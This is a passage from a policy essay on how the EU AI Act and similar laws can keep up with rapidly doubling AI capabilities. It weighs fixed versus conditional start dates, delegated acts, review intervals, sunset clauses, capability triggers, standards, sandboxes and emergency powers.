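The main difficulty is that courts act only after someone has been harmed, has noticed and has sued. If a case takes three years and time horizons double every four months, they will double nine times before the judgment. The judgment may still be useful, because a principle about who pays for a false statement doesn't depend on how long a task the model can do. But a job applicant who can't tell that an agent discriminated against them won't sue. Dickinson's argument also fits the US, where judges develop the common law case by case, better than most of the EU, where courts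 rely more on legislation.

### Strengthen institutions first?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, whereas others ignore the trials or treat them as a reason to expect little change.

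They want reforms of this kind across government and the professions. They also say the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In their view, slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but preserving the status quo shouldn't become a goal in itself.

These priorities make sense whether horizons double every four months or every seven. But a legislator can't use them to decide when a hiring rule should start, and reforming an inspectorate or a court system can take as long as writing a regulation. Resilience therefore works better alongside the AI Act's duties than in place of them.

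### Tying the start date to the standards

The European Commission originally wanted the start dates to depend on progress with the standards. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would have issued a decision once standards, specifications or guidelines provided enough support. The Annex III rules would have started six months after the decision, and the Annex I rules twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or not at all, the Annex III rules would still have started on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules on 2 August 2028.

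Parliament and the Council made those latest dates the fixed dates in the final law. Companies got no more time than the Commission's maximum, but the rules could no longer start earlier. If the Commission had declared the support ready on 2 February 2027, the Annex III rules would have applied from August 2027 and the Annex I rules from February 2028. At a four-month doubling time, the growth factors would have been 8× and 23× instead of 16× and 64×.

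It's hard to know how likely that was. CEN and CENELEC had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, and a decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the Annex III date. But the Commission could also have relied on its own guidelines.

Both Parliament and the Council of the EU rejected the conditional mechanism, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In comments to the Council in early 2026, Ireland called a fixed timetable essential for legal certainty. Parliament's responsible committee gave much the same reason, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Industry was divided, and the technology trade group CCIA Europe asked for the exact dates that are now law.

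Knowing the date in advance helps companies prepare. Under the Commission's plan, a company might have had only six months between learning the date and having to comply, which is short if it has to redesign, test and document a product. The plan would also have let the Commission decide when duties passed by Parliament took effect, and it would have given companies a reason to delay the standards, which their own experts help to write. The plan did set latest dates for the duties to take effect, which limited what anyone could gain from delay.

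A fixed date has the opposite problem, because it takes effect even if the standards aren't ready. The European Union addressed this only by telling the Commission, in a recital, to have the support ready in time. Recitals explain a law but don't create duties. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself, and companies that follow them get the same presumption of compliance as the standards would give them. If the Commission doesn't use that power soon enough, pressure for another postponement will build in 2027 as it did in 2026.

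### Powers to change a law without passing a new one

Legislatures can let the executive update parts of a law. In the EU, the Commission does this through delegated acts, which may change only a law's "non-essential elements". Parliament or the Council can block any delegated act or take the power back.

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to account for better algorithms and hardware. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III. The Omnibus added more powers. For instance, by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough that some AI Act duties needn't also apply. The Commission can therefore use its powers to remove duties too, although in this case the overall level of protection must not fall.

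Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 1.7× in three months and 2.8× in six. Drafting and consultation add more time, but the whole process is still far shorter than the 39 months it took to pass the Act.

The main weakness is that the Commission can change very little. It can add a use to Annex III only within the eight areas already listed, such as employment and education, and only if the risk is at least as great as for the uses already there. It can't add a new ban, so the EU needed a full amendment when apps that create fake nude images spread. It got one quickly because the Omnibus was already under way, and Ireland was among the countries that supported using it for this purpose.

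A broader power would be faster, but it would let officials ban products without a vote in Parliament. A reasonable compromise for thresholds and lists is to have the legislature define their purpose and the Commission only keep them up to date. This requires a clear purpose, which the compute threshold still lacks.

### How often should lawmakers review a threshold?

The Commission might also leave its powers unused, which scheduled reviews are supposed to prevent. The AI Act's 2024 text requires the Commission to check the bans and Annex III once a year. A broader review, which covers whether Annex III needs new areas, is due by 2 August 2028, when the Annex I rules start, and every four years after that. California's SB 53 similarly requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

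The next table shows how far the best AI moves away from a threshold that regulators set at each review to match it. The last column assumes each review takes nine months, from measuring the AI to putting a new threshold into force.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months, with a nine-month procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 64× | 11× | 304× |
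| 12 months | 8× | 3.3× | 38× |
| 6 months | 2.8× | 1.8× | 13× |

Annual reviews are much better than reviews every two years, and reviews every six months look better still. The four-year interval in the AI Act would allow growth of 4,096×. The length of the review procedure matters as much as the interval. If the procedure takes nine months, a new threshold is nine months out of date when it takes effect, and it stays in force until the next one replaces it. Even if regulators started a new review every day, the threshold would lag by 4.8×.

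A regulator can therefore gain as much from a shorter procedure as from more frequent reviews. An annual review that takes three months keeps the threshold within 13×, the same as a six-monthly review that takes nine months. Slow procedure also kept the American notification levels for computers out of date.

#### When staff and tests can't keep up

More frequent reviews also need more staff. If ten people work on each review for nine months, reviewing every two years takes fewer than four full-time staff on average. Reviewing every six months takes 15, and each review starts before the last one has finished. By comparison, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office, its department for enforcing the Act, would need 53 full-time staff for all the new tasks in the Commission's Omnibus proposal. The final law calls for adequate staff and money but leaves the amounts to the EU's budget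 process.

Six-monthly reviews are also limited by how well capabilities can be measured. If the time horizon doubles every four months, reviewers have to detect a change of 2.8×, but METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a 12-fold range. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than that range suggests, because some errors affect both, but reviewers might still be unable to tell whether the longest time horizon had grown 1.5× or 5×. METR's two major updates in 2026 also came ten months apart, so reviewers might well have to reuse a test that had become too easy for the strongest models.

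Changing a threshold on such weak evidence would also make companies adjust their compliance plans every six months, partly in response to noise. For a public threshold, an annual review with a short procedure seems better, plus the power to hold an extra review if something unexpected happens.

Xavier recommends fixed reviews every three or six months, but the framework is for public bodies such as ministries and courts. These bodies can change their own rules on using AI much more easily than a parliament can change a law. The framework also has to work whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up, and nobody has tested it yet.

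Lawmakers could replace some of the reviews with a formula based on training computation, which is easier to measure than ability. The law could cover every model trained with at least a fiftieth of the computation used in the largest known training run, which is roughly where the EU's threshold stood relative to Grok 4. The threshold would then rise automatically as the largest training runs grew. But by 2028, models below the threshold would be exempt from extra duties even if they were more capable than the ones that worried lawmakers in 2024.

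### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This is useful when technology changes quickly, because obsolete rules can expire without anyone having to repeal them.

The European Union put a time limit of this kind on part of the Omnibus. Organisations that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This temporary power expires in late January 2028, about six months before the Annex I rules apply, but the organisations can apply for full approval under the AI Act at any time. A manufacturer that finishes its product in spring 2028 will therefore need an organisation with full approval, and there may not be enough of them unless enough apply in time.

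An expiry date works badly when lawmakers can't agree on what comes next. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the American limits on computer exports, expired in August 2001, and Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In the meantime, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers that they renewed every year, which gave Congress less say over the controls.

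The AI Act instead avoids accidental expiry by automatically renewing the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts after five years, unless Parliament or the Council objects. This is safer but removes most of the pressure to check whether the power still works. A sunset clause would probably be a mistake for the high-risk duties themselves, because companies could delay spending on compliance in the hope that the duties would lapse.

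### Capability triggers

A capability trigger starts a duty when a model shows a specified ability, whatever the date. Lawmakers then don't have to know the doubling time, because the duty starts later if growth slows and sooner if it speeds up. Xavier proposes triggers that also respond to incidents and signs of misuse, and that automatically bring in measures such as independent review, stricter access controls or suspension.

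The AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities is already a trigger of this kind. An independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model qualifies.

If a capability test triggers a legal duty, the timing of that duty depends on how precise the test is. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at the four-month rate. A duty that started when METR's best estimate reached a set limit could start too early or too late. Using the top of the interval instead would start it about ten months earlier, and using the bottom would start it about five months later. The choice of number could therefore move the start date by almost as much as the Omnibus did.

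The problem gets worse when models' abilities exceed what the test can measure. A duty that starts at a time horizon of 100 hours might never start if the test can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Lawmakers can deal with part of the uncertainty by deciding in advance what happens when a test result is unclear. They could presume that a model is above the limit unless the developer shows that it isn't. Large developers would then have a good reason to pay for better tests, but small ones might not be able to afford them, and some harmless models would be regulated unnecessarily. A compute threshold and a requirement to report serious incidents could serve as backups, since neither depends on the same test.

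Companies also object that they can't prepare for a duty with no fixed start date. An earlier warning level would help. If a developer had to notify the regulator when its model reached a quarter of the limit, it would have about eight months to prepare if capability doubled every four months, or 14 months if it doubled every seven. It would have less time if progress came in a sudden jump, which has happened before.

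### Outcomes in the law, details in standards and codes

The AI Act states many of its duties as outcomes and leaves the details to documents that are easier to change. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into three levels. The legislature sets general obligations, standards and more detailed rules apply those obligations to particular technologies, and engineers turn the standards and rules into software requirements and tests. If a test for hiring systems becomes too easy, engineers can replace it without an amendment to the Act.

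The obvious objection is legal uncertainty, because companies don't know exactly what they must do until the lower levels exist. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite research that links this uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. They still think some uncertainty is necessary, because regulators and companies learn what a general requirement means in practice by trying to meet it and arguing about the results. A standard that settles everything too early would cut this learning short. The argument seems right for human oversight of long-running agents, which nobody has much experience with, but it is less convincing for documentation and logs, where a small company mostly needs a clear list of requirements.

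A code of practice can be quicker to write than a standard. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose AI models in about nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems took 41 months. But codes are voluntary, and Meta refused to sign the one for general-purpose models. The Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The EU removed that power in the Omnibus because codes have limited legal effect. Companies can still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate.

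Whoever writes the details decides much of what a duty means. Dickinson's worry about industry influence may apply even more strongly to technical committees than to parliaments, since a large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years and a patients' group usually can't. Excluding companies would make the standards worse, because companies know the most about how the systems work. The EU funds some consumer and worker representatives to take part. The Commission can also refuse to list a weak standard in the Official Journal, and following an unlisted standard gives no presumption of compliance. But the Commission will be under pressure to accept a standard that is already two years late.

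### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. The two agree on a plan. If the company follows the plan in good faith, the regulator won't fine it for breaking the AI Act's rules during the project, but the company still has to pay for any damage it causes.

Every EU country has to set up a sandbox or share one with other countries. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to run one at EU level for the systems it supervises, with priority for small and medium-sized companies. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission planned to open the EU-level sandbox from 2028, after the Annex III rules apply. Companies that make hiring systems will have to use the national sandboxes if they want help before then. The Omnibus also lets makers of Annex I products test high-risk AI in real conditions outside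 a sandbox, subject to safeguards.

A sandbox would let a regulator watch the hypothetical hiring agent at work and see where a recruiter needs to step in, which is hard to learn from paperwork. But a regulator can supervise only a few projects closely, and companies with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. The best AI's horizon also grows 8× during a one-year project if it doubles every four months, so error rates from the sandbox may describe a system that customers have already replaced. Findings about which decisions need human approval should stay useful longer.

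The lessons also have to reach someone who can change the rules. In the scheme that Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe, they go from companies to national authorities and EU-level bodies, which collect them and advise the Commission. If that takes another year, the evidence is six doublings old when the Commission starts drafting. Regulators could shorten the delay by publishing results as each project ends, with the company's trade secrets removed.

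### Emergency powers

A serious new danger may need a response within days, which is too fast for a review or a new standard. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it or take it off the market, and can fine a provider that refuses. National authorities can act against individual AI systems.

National authorities have a harder time stopping many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, because only the AI Office supervises them. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against one of these systems, EU law gives the office up to four months to say whether it will. At the headline rate, AI capability doubles in that time. The AI Office can respond sooner, and presumably would in an emergency, but the law sets no shorter deadline for urgent requests.

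An emergency power can be useful without a forecast, but a government may use it carelessly or for political reasons, as critics suspected when the US withdrew two Anthropic models without a published test. The law can reduce this risk by defining an emergency, requiring the government to publish its reasons, giving the company quick access to a court and limiting how long an order lasts. For example, an order could expire after 30 days unless the government presented its evidence. That would allow time to investigate, and the best AI's horizon would grow by only about 19%, so the other rules wouldn't fall much further behind.
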